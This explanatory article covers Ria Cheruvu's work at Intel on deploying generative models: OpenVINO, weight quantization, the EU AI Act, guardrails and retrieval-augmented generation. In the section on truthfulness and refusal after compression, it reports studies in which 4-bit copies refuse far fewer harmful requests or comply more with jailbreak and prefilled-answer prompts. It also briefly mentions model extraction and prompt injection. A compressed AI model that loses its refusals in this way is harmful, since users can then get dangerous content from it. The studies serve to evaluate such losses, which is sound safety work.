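# Ria Cheruvu on trustworthy deployment of generative AI and large language models

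## Cheruvu's role at Intel and the public record

Ria Cheruvu is an AI architect and instructor who spent her early career at the American chip maker Intel. She worked first on making neural networks run efficiently, then on AI ethics, and from 2023 on promoting generative AI to software developers. Her main subject is deployment, when a trained model goes into a product and people start to rely on its output. In podcasts, talks, online courses and a white paper, she has taught developers how to run large models responsibly on ordinary computers.

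Cheruvu has since left Intel. On her undated personal website, she describes herself as a Senior Trustworthy AI Architect at NVIDIA, Intel's rival in AI chips, working on systems for settings with strict security, privacy and regulatory demands. But her best-documented statements on generative models date from her time at Intel, which published or paid for most of them.

### Generative models and OpenVINO

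A generative model produces new text, images or audio from patterns in its training data. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Most image generators from Cheruvu's years at Intel, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to training pictures and train the model to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's written prompt.

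Inference means running a trained model to get an output. A company may train a model once, but it runs inference on every request, which is why speed and memory matter so much in deployment. Reliability is also a concern because LLMs can hallucinate, producing fluent output that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. This can happen because LLMs generate probable text, and a probable sentence can still be untrue.

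Cheruvu gave an early, rougher explanation in 2022, when Intel interviewed her for a podcast at its Innovation event. She described generative AI as digesting a large database of samples and then outputting a "reconstruction". This fits the noise removal in a diffusion model fairly well but fits an LLM badly, and it could leave a listener thinking that these systems mostly reassemble stored items. She acknowledged that she was still reading up on Stable Diffusion, which had become popular only about two months before.

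OpenVINO, the product she later promoted, is Intel's open-source toolkit for converting, compressing and running trained models. Developers build models in software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, but a model saved from one of these may not run well on a given chip. OpenVINO converts the model into a common file format, called the intermediate representation, and runs it on a computer's main processor, graphics processor or other hardware. Intel first built the toolkit for computer vision (software that interprets images) and later extended it to LLMs and image generators. It is free to use, but Intel tunes it for Intel chips, which gives developers who adopt it another reason to buy them.

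### From optimization to evangelism

In *Ethics in AI* (2023), the first episode of Intel's podcast *Technically Speaking*, Cheruvu recalled joining the company in 2018 as a 14-year-old intern. Three teams interviewed her. One worked on AI in health care, one on software development and profiling (measuring where a program spends its time), and one on optimizing deep learning (the training and use of many-layered neural networks) for particular hardware. She chose optimization because she had always been interested in how hardware and software work together. In a way, she returned to it in her later job with OpenVINO, which does the same sort of work.

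About two years later she became a full-time employee, and Intel introduced her on another of its podcasts as lead architect for AI ethics in its Internet of Things Group, the division for connected devices such as shop kiosks and hospital equipment. She had come to AI ethics through security. Much of the conversation concerns attacks such as model extraction, in which someone who can only send queries to a model uses its answers to build a copy. She also described a conflict between transparency and security, which she raised again in 2022. A system that lets users see how it reaches its decisions also lets attackers see this.

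Cheruvu worked inside one engineering group at Intel, largely on tools, so her title may suggest more authority than she had. Lama Nachman, whom Cheruvu calls a mentor, led responsible AI work for the whole company. Cheruvu led a team that built explainability software, including saliency maps, which are images that mark the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction. When she talks about Intel's governance guardrails, the internal rules on what the company builds and releases, she is describing Nachman's programme, and she credits Nachman with the term.

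Cheruvu moved into generative AI in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Metis Strategy's *Ethical AI* (2023), the notes to a February interview on the consultancy's *Technovation* podcast, still lists her as AI Ethics Lead Architect, now in Intel's Network and Edge group. By July, UXL Foundation's *Ria Cheruvu AI 2023* (2023), a speaker biography, lists her as "AI SW Lead Architect and AI Evangelist". In October she told Intel's interviewer that generative AI now took up much of her time, and that she looked into ethical and explainable AI tools as part of her "path finding", or exploratory work. Ethics was therefore probably the smaller part of her job during the period when she spoke most about trustworthy generative models.

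In the software industry, an evangelist is an employee who persuades outside developers to adopt a technology, mainly by teaching them to use it. Cheruvu called herself "a marketer and an advocate for these technologies". She made very short demos and tutorials that quickly showed developers what a model did and how to apply it. The OpenVINO team also wanted to hear what developers found difficult. That autumn she was preparing a demo that chained several LLMs together, each taking the previous one's output as its input, and she said it could be "a nightmare" to get the dependencies to work.

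Her account of audio generation in insight.tech's *Generative AI Composes New Opportunities in Audio Creation*, a February 2024 interview, gives a better picture of the work. She talked about OpenVINO Notebooks, a public collection of worked examples that developers can run and alter. One example uses Riffusion, which makes short pieces of music from a written prompt, and she and colleagues had used it to produce pop beats in the style of Taylor Swift. Intel engineers then turned code from the notebooks into a finished feature, as an evangelist hopes developers elsewhere will do. They rewrote the code from Python into C++, a faster language, and put it into a plugin for the free audio editor Audacity. A musician could highlight a passage and have the model continue it without leaving the editor.

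In the same interview, Cheruvu simplified how Riffusion works, telling insight.tech that it adapts Stable Diffusion to generate waveforms instead of images. According to OpenVINO's tutorial, the model generates spectrograms, which are images that plot a sound's pitch against time, and separate software then converts them into audio. The simplification is harmless for a musician, but a developer trying to work out why the output sounds wrong would need the correct version, because the fault could be in the image or in the conversion.

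Cheruvu also taught while at Intel. She lists courses on ethical AI with Udacity and on pre-trained LLMs with Pluralsight, both online training companies. In a January 2025 careers interview, 2B Bolder Podcast's *Ria Cheruvu AI Architect, ML Engineer and Data Scientist*, she counted eight courses in two years. The host introduced her as an AI architect at Intel, so her move to NVIDIA must have come later.

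### Ethical AI and responsible AI

In a 2023 interview with Intel, Cheruvu defined ethical AI as the "socio-technical development" of AI systems, with a focus on implications and intentions. Socio-technical means that the object of study is the model together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a purely technical test can measure how accurately a camera system detects hard hats. But as her 2022 interview with Intel illustrates, a system installed for that purpose also records where each worker is and when, and a manager could use it to police breaks. The intention was safety, but one implication is surveillance, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

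The same model can therefore need different controls for different uses. Cheruvu wanted the strictest controls where AI helps decide who gets a job or a school place, and much lighter ones for games and photo filters. She praised the European Commission's proposed AI law for sorting systems by risk in this way, but said its treatment of general-purpose AI needed more work. That reservation applies directly to LLMs, which are harder to classify by use than a hard-hat detector because the same LLM may draft a poem and screen a job application.

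She gave Metis Strategy a second definition, describing ethical AI as a "landscape overview of the harms of AI" and how to mitigate them, together with the benefits and how to help the public perceive those accurately. Including the benefits is convenient for someone about to become an evangelist, since it makes explaining them part of ethics. But the definition calls for accuracy, so an advocate who overstates what a product can do fails to meet it.

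Cheruvu told Intel that energy efficiency belongs among the principles of AI ethics, and that one way to improve it is to optimize models so that they use less computing power. Intel's OpenVINO is designed to do that. Smaller models do need less power per answer, so the overlap between her ethics and Intel's product is real. But because Intel's commercial interests and Cheruvu's ethical principles will often support the same advice, it is hard to tell from the advice alone which is the reason for it.

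Cheruvu distinguishes "responsible AI" from "ethical AI" only loosely. In 2022 she explained that she and others choose the word "ethics" to signal consequences for society beyond the technical mechanisms for explainability or privacy. In 2023 she used "responsible AI" when describing best practices for organizations, starting with internal assessments of where they use AI, how they ship the results outside, and how they manage change. These uses suggest that ethical AI is the wider inquiry into what a system does to people, and responsible AI is the set of procedures a company adopts in response. She does not keep to this division, however. In the 2022 interview she uses both names for one young field and says that both make listeners think of society at large.

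The definitions leave open how to settle a conflict between principles, as she knew. Fairness has several competing measures, and she warned that a team optimizing for one can make another worse. She reported colleagues' complaints about rules that require things nobody can yet test for. She was also wary of engineers acting as philosophers, and thought that ten or more disciplines had a part in the field. These views are sensible but may not be much help to a developer who is about to release a product. Her practical advice is in her remarks on testing and disclosure.

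### How far to trust the record

The last two items on the list are a podcast episode and a white paper. *Climbing the GenAI decision tree*, an April 2024 episode from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, is about how an organization should choose between building its own model and the alternatives. The episode is labeled "Sponsored by Intel", and its notes refer listeners to OpenVINO Notebooks. The white paper, Intel's *Optimizing Large Language Models with the OpenVINO™ Toolkit*, which Cheruvu wrote with her colleague Ryan Loney, is about compressing LLMs to run on smaller machines. Intel's document library lists it as updated in March 2025, but Srivats (2025), in another Intel paper, *Decentralizing Generative AI (GenAI) Inference*, dates it to April 2024.

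| Date | Item | Intel's part | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Intel podcast on deep learning and AI ethics | Publisher | Transcript |
| 2022 | Intel podcast from the Innovation event | Publisher | Transcript |
| February 2023 | Metis Strategy, *Technovation* | None stated | Summary and one quotation |
| October 2023 | Intel podcast, *Technically Speaking* | Publisher | Transcript with many errors |
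| February 2024 | insight.tech on audio generation | Owner of the site | Edited transcript |
| April 2024 | Stack Overflow podcast | Sponsor | Episode notes and a transcript section |
| April 2024 | Intel white paper | Publisher | Full paper |
| January 2025 | 2B Bolder Podcast | None stated; the host once worked in Intel marketing | Transcript |

Most of this is unrehearsed speech, so it would be unfair to draw conclusions from single words. The October 2023 transcript needs particular care. It gives OpenVINO as "Open Veno" and some product that is now hard to identify as "Intel Cno". Cheruvu also very likely said "gravity" where it has "levity" in the technology's disadvantages.

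Because of Intel's money, Cheruvu's claims about how well OpenVINO works need evidence from other sources, but there is no reason on that account to doubt her description of what a diffusion model is or what an evangelist does. She told insight.tech that compression can halve a model's size while OpenVINO keeps performance "very similar", but she named neither a model nor a test. Her interviewer did not ask for either, and later remarked that Intel is "always leading the way". An independent host might have asked which tasks got worse, or how a competitor's toolkit compares.

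Her remarks against Intel's interest deserve more credit, because nobody was paying her to make them. On the company's podcast, she said she was not enthusiastic about technology that lets one person pass for another, and that people had stopped discussing privacy techniques popular two years earlier as the hype shifted to other things. Asked how she reassures people who are nervous about AI, she offered an "honest assessment of the technology," which meant finding out what it contributes to the problem at hand and, if it contributes nothing, asking whether anyone needs it.

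## Compressing models and running them on local hardware

A company that does need a language model has to decide where to get one. In the April 2024 podcast episode, Cheruvu and her hosts treated this as a decision tree. Stack Overflow's notes add two problems that continue after the choice, maintaining the model and directing each workload to a suitable machine. *Building your GenAI tech stack*, Stack Overflow's own guide, describes the options more fully. A company that builds its own model gets control and security, but will struggle to match the quality of the big models. It can buy access to a big model for a monthly or per-token fee, and so use the results of years of work that it could hardly duplicate. It can also "borrow" an open model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own data.

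According to the guide, buying is likely to become more attractive as models become interchangeable. Cheruvu's white paper is for companies that use an existing open model instead. In a condensed version, *Why and How to Use OpenVINO™ Toolkit to Deploy Faster, Smaller LLMs*, the developer downloads a finished open model, such as the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and runs it without further training. This avoids the cost of training, but the company inherits the model's errors and its tendencies to refuse or answer dangerous requests. Compression then changes the model in ways the developer may not notice.

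### From a downloaded model to an answer

The process has six steps:

1. **Convert.** A tool rewrites the model in OpenVINO's intermediate representation, which consists of an XML file describing the network and a binary file holding the weights. This takes a while, so the developer does it once and saves the result.
2. **Compress.** An option on the conversion command stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits each.
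3. **Compile.** OpenVINO prepares the model for a particular processor.
4. **Tokenize.** A tokenizer turns the user's text into a sequence of numbers, one for each token.
5. **Generate.** The program runs the next-token loop, always taking the most probable token, until it reaches an end marker or a set limit.
6. **Detokenize.** The program turns the chosen numbers back into text.

During generation, the program passes the model only the newest token, because the model keeps its calculations for the earlier ones in memory. The developer has to clear this memory before starting an unrelated text. Otherwise the previous request stays in the context, which on a shared kiosk would be a privacy fault even if no data had left the machine. A smaller problem is that the sample code stops after 10 tokens, although the answer printed beneath it has 15 words, so a developer who copies the code will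 get an incomplete sentence.

Developers can write such a program in two ways. With software from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the open models, it takes only a few lines of Python, but the application needs gigabytes of supporting software and the developer can change fewer settings. OpenVINO's native interface needs only hundreds of megabytes and also works in C++, but the developer must write the generation loop by hand.

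By September, Hugging Face's *Optimize and deploy models with Optimum-Intel and OpenVINO GenAI* (2024) recommended a newer OpenVINO interface that removes this trade-off by running the loop for the developer, in Python or C++, with few dependencies. The handwritten loop is now mainly useful for learning how generation works.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number. A group of neighboring weights shares a scale *S*, which is the size of one step, and a zero point *Z*, which is the whole number that stands for zero. From a stored number *q*, the program recovers an approximate weight *w*:

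*w* ≈ *S* × (*q* − *Z*)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can hold 16 values, from 0 to 15, so the range divides into 15 steps and *S* is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. *Z* is 6, because −0.30 is six steps below zero. A weight of 0.12 is 2.4 steps above zero, which rounds to 2, so the program stores 2 + 6 = 8 and later recovers 0.10. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.025. With 8 bits there are 255 steps, and the largest error is about 0.0015.

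Engineers call this asymmetric quantization because the range need not center on zero. OpenVINO also has a symmetric 4-bit mode that fixes *Z* at 8, according to *Neural Network Compression Framework (NNCF)*, a copy of the compression tool's readme. This mode is faster but can fit the weights less closely. With the simplest choice of scale, the steps in the example would have to be about 0.064 to reach 0.45, and three of the 16 values would go unused.

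A model's seven billion weights take up 28 GB of memory at 32 bits per weight, 14 GB at 16, 7 GB at 8 and 3.5 GB at 4. Actual 4-bit files are larger, so the label is approximate. If each group of 64 weights also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, that adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 3.9 GB. OpenVINO also keeps certain layers at 8 bits, including the embeddings, which turn tokens into the numbers the network works on. If those layers hold a tenth of the weights, the total is about 4.2 GB. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports measured averages of 5.2 and 4.9 bits per weight for two models sold as 4-bit.

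### Is the accuracy really similar?

According to the condensed white paper, compression can shrink an LLM to a quarter or an eighth of its size with similar accuracy. Those fractions are relative to an original with 32 bits per weight, but many open models now come in 16. In an example in OpenVINO's *LLM Weight Compression*, 4-bit compression shrinks the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 from 16.1 GB to 4.8 GB, or 30% of its size. Even from 32 bits, Llama 2 7B shrinks only to about a sixth of its size, from 25.1 GB to 4.0 GB. Cheruvu gives a more modest figure on insight.tech, a halving, which is right for a model that goes from 16 bits to 8.

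The white paper's description of "similar accuracy" is fair for 8-bit weights but rather generous for 4-bit weights. OpenVINO's own documentation rates the accuracy loss as low for 8-bit weights, medium for asymmetric 4-bit weights and high for symmetric ones. It doesn't quantify these ratings, but it does list perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. In OpenVINO's examples, the symmetric mode raises perplexity by 2% to 7%. Hugging Face reports a perplexity of 7.34 for the original Llama 3.1 8B, 7.35 at 8 bits and 7.83 at 4 bits.

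Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text rather than how accurately it answers questions, so OpenVINO is wrong to describe it as "a measurement of response accuracy". A compressed model may predict encyclopedia articles almost as well as the original and still give worse answers, or answer requests that the original would have refused.

### Truthfulness and refusal after compression

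Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, had models label simple statements as true or false. On plain affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97.2% of the time at 16 bits and 95.1% or 96.8% at 4 bits, depending on the method. At 2 bits, it fell to 85.1% in one version and 68.5% in another. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 13B answered truthfully 67.8% of the time before compression and about 64.5% after. These losses at 4 bits are small, but at least one other was unexpectedly large. On statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5 14B dropped from 91.8% to 73.7% with the compression method AWQ, while another method, GPTQ, slightly improved its score.

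Compression seems to do more harm when a model has to recall an exact name. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examines shell commands that install software packages. LLMs sometimes invent a package name, and an attacker can then publish malware under it. The paper reports that invented names rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4 bits, where the smaller models became nearly unusable for the task. A true-or-false test probably misses much of this damage, since recognizing a fact is easier than producing one.

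The way a model chooses each token may explain this. A small rounding error can change the choice when the top two tokens score closely, but not when one is far ahead. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues that the new choice is usually a mistake the model already made occasionally. In its tests of models that call software tools, only 0.18% of failures after compression were new. Google's Gemma 4 already tended to make up tools, and compression made it do so more often. If this is right, the original model's mistakes are a good guide to which failures compression will make more common.

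Refusals are harder to predict. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, output quality held up while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine dangerous cases were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points even as the quality score rose by 8. At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 3 points. An LLM labeled the responses, but a second LLM relabeled a large sample and confirmed all of the dangerous cases.

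In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three small models and found that 4-bit compression made one more likely to produce harmful content and another less likely. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests before compression and 24.2% at 4 bits. In a second test, which used 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% before compression and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

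Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. On average these had almost no effect, so the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding in each copy. With only half the real rounding error, Llama predicted ordinary text nearly as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. A developer who checks only perplexity could easily miss such a change.

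The two studies seem to disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. After compression with AWQ, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell 23 points in Kadadekar's copy, while Kaya's copy showed no clear change on jailbreaks. But the studies used different prompts and different compression software, so each copy had its own rounding errors, and both results may well be correct. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods and likewise found no single best one at 4 bits.

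Larger models may withstand compression better. Ferrara found that Qwen3.6 27B refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every level of compression, down to about 1 bit per weight. But roughly a quarter of its answers to open-ended questions contained a stereotype. Ferrara calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization, but the evidence for an increase is weak. An independent judge model flagged stereotypes in 24% of the 4-bit copy's answers and 27% of the 1-bit copy's, and Ferrara treats the trend as provisional. The evidence is stronger that a model can pass the usual refusal tests and still give biased answers.

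None of these figures comes from a model compressed with OpenVINO's own tool, although the tool offers AWQ as an option. One of its example commands calibrates the rounding on Wikipedia text, which is unlikely to contain the kind of refusals a chatbot should give. Hugging Face recommends calibrating on text that resembles the actual use. A developer with enough memory should choose 8 bits. A developer who uses 4 bits should run the original and the compressed copy on the same prompts, including some that the model should refuse, and record which copy went into the product.

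### Images and sound

For Cheruvu's diffusion examples, speed is a bigger problem than memory. Stable Diffusion has a denoising network of 860 million weights and a text encoder of 123 million, according to OpenVINO's tutorial. At 16 bits per weight, these take about 2 GB, far less than a 7-billion-weight LLM. But the program has to run the denoising network on the whole picture at every step. Riffusion has the same bottleneck. In her insight.tech interview, Cheruvu named fast run time as one of the common "pain points" of generative AI. Compression can help with speed too, though errors from rounding the weights affect every step and can build up.

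The Audacity plugin is a good use for a compressed model because the user can judge the result. A musician compares the model's continuation with the original passage by ear and deletes the continuation if it sounds wrong. A small loss of accuracy matters more when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, because they usually cannot judge the answer themselves.

### The case for local deployment

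Cheruvu's case begins with the drawbacks of very large models. The white paper's abstract, on Intel's site, mentions the difficulty of fitting them onto small devices, their need for an internet connection, and their power use and environmental impact. She still saw a use for the cloud, telling Intel's insight.tech that musicians might gather and annotate recordings there with collaborators, then generate beats on a PC while "sitting in a room" together. An Intel article on hybrid inference goes further, describing the PC as "the default home for inference" and limiting the cloud to work where it adds clear value.

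The fullest argument from privacy and cost comes from her colleague Srivats, who works in product marketing. The privacy argument is sound up to a point. A model running on a laptop can process a prompt without sending it to anyone else's server, which matters a great deal for medical records or legal drafts. But Srivats overstates the benefit in saying that local deployment avoids the risk of breaches associated with the cloud and ensures that data stays on the device. Someone can steal the laptop, and the application around the model can still send data out. European data protection law also applies to personal data on a company's own machines. In a hybrid system, privacy depends on the rule for which prompts go to the cloud.

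Running a model locally can keep prompts private, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Local models are usually much smaller than the best cloud models, so a company may be giving up some accuracy for privacy. That can be a good choice for summarizing a confidential document the user knows well, but a poor one when the user needs facts from the model itself.

Srivats treats the computer as money already spent, so each further answer costs almost nothing. This is plausible for an office that already owns suitable machines, but the paper gives no cost comparison, and many older machines will not be suitable. In the paper's tests, loading a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B raised memory use by 9 GB, almost twice the 4.8 GB that OpenVINO gives for a similar 4-bit model. A speaker in *Cloud? No Thanks!*, a PyCon DE talk in favor of running models on a PC, conceded that anyone who needs more computing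 power has to upgrade the hardware.

Srivats measured energy use. On a recent Intel laptop chip, Llama 3.1 8B produced about 20 tokens a second while the machine drew 25 watts, or 1.2 joules per token. At that rate, a 512-token answer would take 25 seconds and use about as much energy as a 10-watt bulb does in a minute. The previous generation of chip used 2.0 joules per token. A model with 1 billion weights used only 0.3 joules per token on the newer chip, which supports Cheruvu's view that smaller models save energy. But the paper compares Intel chips only with each other, not with a data center. A server that handles many requests at once could use less energy per token than a laptop serving one person. ACM Queue says only that local inference could "potentially" reduce energy use, and these measurements don't show whether it does.

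Srivats's case is weakest under the heading "Low Maintenance". The paper recommends updating local models once a year, but notes that lightweight models often change in six-month cycles. A school or clinic on that schedule could be two generations behind, and a year is far too long to wait for a security fix. A cloud provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once, whereas a company that installed the model locally has to find the fault, prepare a new version, test it again after compression and get it onto every device. If prompts and answers never leave the laptop, the company will not see the bad ones unless its users report them.

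## Testing and restricting what a model produces

A company whose users rarely report bad answers has to find them before release or catch them as the model produces them. Cheruvu's remarks on hiring tools and photo filters showed that she thought the effort should depend on the use. On Intel's podcast Cyber Security Inside (2022), she also treated health-care chatbots as a separate case, with obligations suited to their own risks.

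The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the ranking by risk that she had praised in the Commission's proposal:

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading emotions at work or school | A ban, with narrow exceptions |
| High risk | Screening job applicants; deciding school admissions | Risk management, testing, records and human oversight |
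| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Most games and photo filters | Almost nothing |

The bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for hiring and education to December 2027 at the latest. Developers of hiring or education tools should check which date applies.

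Rules in force since August 2025 partly address Cheruvu's reservation about general-purpose AI. They require developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, and the most powerful models also need adversarial testing. But a company that uses a general LLM to rank job applicants takes on the high-risk duties itself, which could easily surprise someone who has followed the white paper and downloaded a ready-made Llama model.

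Human oversight is useful only at the right point in the process. On the 2B Bolder Podcast, Cheruvu gave the example of a screening model that misses a good résumé because the résumé lacks a couple of keywords. A recruiter who reads only the résumés the model passed will never see that one.

A hiring example illustrates Cheruvu's warning about fairness measures. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 60 in A and 30 in B are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool picks exactly those 90. It treats all qualified applicants alike, but A's selection rate is twice B's. To select 45 from each group, the employer would have to reject 15 qualified people from A and take 15 unqualified people from B. Testing can reveal this conflict, but the employer still has to decide which measure matters for the job.

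She did not name the regulation that her colleagues thought impossible to test. A good candidate is the requirement in the Commission's original proposal that training data for high-risk systems be "free of errors and complete". Nobody could verify that for millions of records. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", which a company can attempt, though an inspector may find it hard to judge whether it did enough.

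### Two kinds of guardrail

Nachman's governance guardrails at Intel are guidelines meant to help managers, marketers and engineers understand the implications of what they produce and decide which technical safeguards to add, preferably before development starts. They could stop a company from releasing a voice-cloning tool, for example. But when Intel's interviewer asked Cheruvu for an example of a hard ethical question the company had resolved, she cited generative AI as a whole, so it is hard to tell how often the guidelines have changed a product.

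Stopping a released chatbot from insulting a customer takes a runtime guardrail, a software check on what enters or leaves the model, because governance cannot do it. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes one design, in which detectors look for problem content and a central program, the orchestrator, routes text between them and the LLM. This is practical for a downloaded model because the company deploying it does not have to retrain it. Intel also promotes a Dynamo AI product that runs such checks on a PC through OpenVINO, so the text need not leave the machine.

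Cheruvu's approach to generative AI is to examine the inputs, the outputs and the overall model. She conceded that this may sound simplistic, but it helps show where each check belongs. In a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, an input filter can reject an attempt to override the pharmacy's instructions, or remove a customer's name before the text reaches the model. The developers can test the model for bias and for refusals, including after compression. A content filter usually checks the model's draft answer and passes it, blocks it or replaces it with a standard message. It can also check the input and reject a harmful request before the model processes it.

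Companies that buy access to a closed model get high-quality output but cannot see how the model produces it, according to Intel's *AI Development*, a podcast episode with Cheruvu's colleague Ezequiel Lanza and Daniel Whitenack of the company Prediction Guard. These companies can still check the model's inputs and outputs.

Output filters also cause delay. At the laptop speed that Srivats measured, a 512-token answer takes about 25 seconds to generate. If the filter waits for the whole answer, the user sees nothing for that long. If it checks a sentence at a time, the user may see the harmless beginning of an answer that turns harmful later.

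A guardrail may also cover less of a product than its name suggests. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, part of a business software platform, checks all generative features for prompt injection (text that tries to override the developer's instructions). It checks only some of them for offensive content, and its filter for sensitive topics such as employee pay covers only the chatbot. The *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Content Safety* (2025) describes a taxonomy of 314 AI risks that puts violence, hate and self-harm under content safety, and unauthorized medical or legal advice under operational risk. The pharmacy's filter might therefore miss a wrong dose in a polite answer, even if it catches every insult.

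### What a content filter costs

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful answers blocks 190 and lets 10 through. If it also blocks 3% of the 9,800 harmless answers, or 294, then most of the 484 answers it blocks are harmless.

As harmful answers become rarer, the filter blocks more good answers for each harmful one it stops. If only 0.2% of 10,000 answers are harmful, the same filter stops 19 of the 20 and still blocks about 299 good ones. This supports Cheruvu's preference for light controls on games and photo filters, where harmful outputs are rarer and each one missed does less damage. A medical chatbot needs a different setting, because even 10 harmful answers may be too many and the developer may accept losing far more good ones to reduce that number.

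### Changing answers and false answers

Cheruvu does not explain hallucination in detail in her long interviews with Intel, insight.tech and 2B Bolder. The closest she comes is a 2023 list of problems with LLMs, which includes "changing outputs", little predictability and difficulty in benchmarking. She does not discuss hallucination in Mashable's *Intel’s 20-year-old AI ethicist, who graduated high school at 11* (2024) either, but she says there that a user can take on only so much responsibility and that providers and developers have to take on some of it. That is a good reason to catch false answers before users see them.

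ServiceNow warns its customers that the same input can produce different outputs. This happens mainly because many programs pick at random among the likelier tokens. The white paper's loop always picks the most probable token, so it will normally give the same output for the same input, but that output may still be false.

Variation in a model's answers makes faults harder to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 100 runs, a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly miss it. The tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. *Emerging Patterns in Building GenAI Products* (Subramaniam, 2025) gives repeated testing a central role in keeping such systems within sensible limits.

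Cheruvu was more concrete about testing in her 2022 interview with Intel, though her examples did not involve LLMs. Her team had shown an image classifier a cat wrapped in a blanket, and the model labeled it a kite or a burrito, despite training on millions of pictures. She also said that developers have the correct answers during training but not after release, when people have to review the outputs. Her example was a restaurant robot that has excellent scores but keeps bumping into tables. A support chatbot could likewise do well on a benchmark and still send customers to an office that has closed.

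*Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) reports that researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. The term can cover output that is factually wrong, unfaithful to the input or logically inconsistent. A summary that repeats a mistake in its source is factually wrong but still faithful, while adding a fact from elsewhere makes a summary unfaithful even if the fact is true.

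Shiledarbaxi's *Vectara Minimizes LLM Hallucinations for Secure and High-quality Enterprise AI* summarizes a webinar on hallucination that Intel held with Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. The explanations come from Vectara's speakers rather than from Cheruvu. In one example, a user asks for the interest rate on a 20-year fixed mortgage. The model may reply with a single figure from its training data, when the useful answer is that rates depend on the market and the borrower's credit score. Vectara's detection model compares a summary with the facts the LLM was supposed to use. It can flag a figure that appears nowhere in the source, but it cannot detect that the source is out of date.

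According to Intel's event page *Tackle LLM Hallucinations at Scale in the Enterprise*, an Intel model had the lowest hallucination rate for its size on Vectara's leaderboard. Both companies had something to sell, and the leaderboard tests how models summarize supplied text, so a good score is weak evidence of how accurately they answer from memory.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an LLM relevant documents to answer from. In Intel's *What is RAG?*, Lanza describes it as a way to get answers on topics the model "wasn't trained on". The fullest account of the steps is in Intel's *LLM Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) with OpenVINO™ and LangChain*:

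1. Before release, a program splits the company's documents into short chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program stores the vectors in a database.
2. When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too.
3. The program finds the chunks whose vectors are most similar to the question's, perhaps 25 of them.
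4. A reranking model, which is slower but more accurate, can then choose the best five.
5. The program puts those chunks into the prompt, along with an instruction to answer only from them, and the LLM writes the answer.

The company can correct a document without retraining the model, and the answer can cite its source. Both are advantages over relying on what the model learned in training. Both also suit local deployment, although Intel's demonstration needs about 10 GB of memory for its three models.

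Intel's paper says that RAG "significantly reduces" the likelihood of hallucination, but gives no measurement with that claim. RAG should help because copying a premium from a page in the prompt is easier than recalling it from training. But errors are still possible. Suppose a health insurer's document says that a plan covers physiotherapy, and the next paragraph limits this to six sessions. If the program splits the document between those two paragraphs, it may retrieve the rule without the limit. The search may also return last year's plan. And because the instruction to use only the supplied text is only more text in the prompt, the LLM can fail to follow it and fill a gap from its training when it should respond that the supplied text doesn't contain the answer.

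Better search can fix some of this. According to OpenSearch, Laysa Uchoa of the consultancy NordCloud gave a 2026 conference presentation on production systems whose hallucination rates fell by more than 80%. The changes included combining keyword search with vector search and splitting documents more carefully. This is a practitioner's result rather than a controlled trial, and the benefit to users depends on the original error rate. An 80% cut would reduce a 20% error rate to 4%, which might be acceptable for finding a film but not for checking a drug interaction.

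Results from consumer products are less encouraging. Brodsky, in *Can we trust the machines?*, reports a European Broadcasting Union study in which nearly half of the answers from major AI assistants misrepresented facts or fabricated citations. That somewhat overstates the share of false answers, since the broadcasters' 2025 report found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers but major inaccuracies in 20%. The assistants could search the web, so access to documents had not solved the problem. Newer assistants may do better, and the study did not test the same assistants without search.

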